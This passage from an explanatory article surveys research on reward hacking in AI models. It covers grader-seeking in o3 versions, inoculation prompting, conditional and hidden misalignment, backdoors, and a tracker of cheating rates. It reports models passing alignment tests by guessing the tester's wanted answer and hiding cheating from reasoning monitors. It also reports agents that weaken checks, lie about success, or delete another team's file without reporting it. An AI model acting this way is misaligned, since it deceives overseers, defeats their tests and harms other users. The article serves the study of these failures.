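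Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is already near 0% or 100%, because it has little room to move. For their wider tests, the researchers therefore used log-odds. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of some behaviour in the two copies, the gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

For the broken promises, this comes to about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. That means believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68.

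The wider tests used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that training had just made the model more responsive to whatever it read. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

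These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The upward trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Still, the researchers found a similar change in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A reward-seeking model could pass many alignment tests in the same way, by working out which answer the tester wants.

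Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem either. In the researchers' own tests, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took a final action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Probes may help find the cases that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was evidently using that representation.

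### Giving a model permission to cheat

Developers can't find and remove every flaw that a model could exploit, but inoculation prompting can limit the damage from the ones they miss. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the bad behaviour, such as a statement that any trick that passes the tests is acceptable. The developer leaves this instruction out when people use the model.

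The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, strict warnings against reward hacking increased the wider misalignment, while prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced it. Anthropic says it already uses such prompts.

One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating after a developer has forbidden it also reinforces disobedience. If the developer permits the cheating, the model is following instructions and has less reason to connect cheating with deception or sabotage.

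A simpler cause may also lie in how training adjusts probabilities. When a model trains on an answer to which it gives probability $p$, the push on that answer's log-odds is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose a model would cheat 2% of the time without permission and 90% of the time when the prompt permits it. The push from each rewarded example of cheating is then proportional to 0.98 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. In the second case, the prompt already produces the behaviour, so training has much less to change in the model itself.

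*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers some evidence that the instruction has to account for the behaviour. The researchers trained models on data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off malicious answers. An instruction saying that the model is malicious when it sees "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor from working, even though it didn't specify which token. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective.

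However, the explanation based on disobedience has a problem. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse treatment, telling their models very strongly never to hack. The models obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating as training continued, but they became no more misaligned in other ways. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the ban, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

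### Misalignment that the usual tests miss

Inoculation can also confine bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in a special format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

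The researchers repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When they removed the instruction after training, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. When they restored it, the models did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told to be funny while role-playing, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

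These models learned from fixed examples written by somebody else, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately false answers to trivia questions, then trained it on them with an inoculation instruction. When they later used the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's false answers. Similar instructions no longer had any effect on the version trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic probably trains its models on their own answers and includes written reasoning, so they may be less affected than the Hitler example suggests, but this experiment still wasn't reinforcement learning.

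Another remedy, mixing harmless examples into the training data, can also hide misalignment from standard tests. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers like computer code, the figure was 22.3%.

Researchers are now trying to predict which prompts bring suppressed behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective prompts produce internal activations close to those from the inoculation instruction. Comparing activations predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing wording, so it might help developers choose which prompts to test. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a selective form of inoculation, meant to narrow the range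 of triggers and preserve the traits developers want.

Developers can also watch a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Rogero warns against using such a monitor as part of the reward, because the model would be penalised only for cheating it writes about, and can learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of how models behave on safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are six of the 20 models tested, with figures from the tracker and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

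| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models score almost as far apart as the best and worst models in the table, so a model's developer alone is a poor predictor of its score. With only 25 scenarios, a single one can also affect a score a lot. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

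The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures what agents do, not whether they recognise it as wrong. In one task, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have decided that the deletion didn't matter, or it may never have considered the other team, and better judgement would help only in the second case.

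Gray Swan also has commercial interests in this field. It does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this secrecy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

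Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In an early 2026 evaluation cited by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a difficult programming test. Thaman's benchmark likewise showed that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. Cheating also happens outside tests. In another study Rogero cites, the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.
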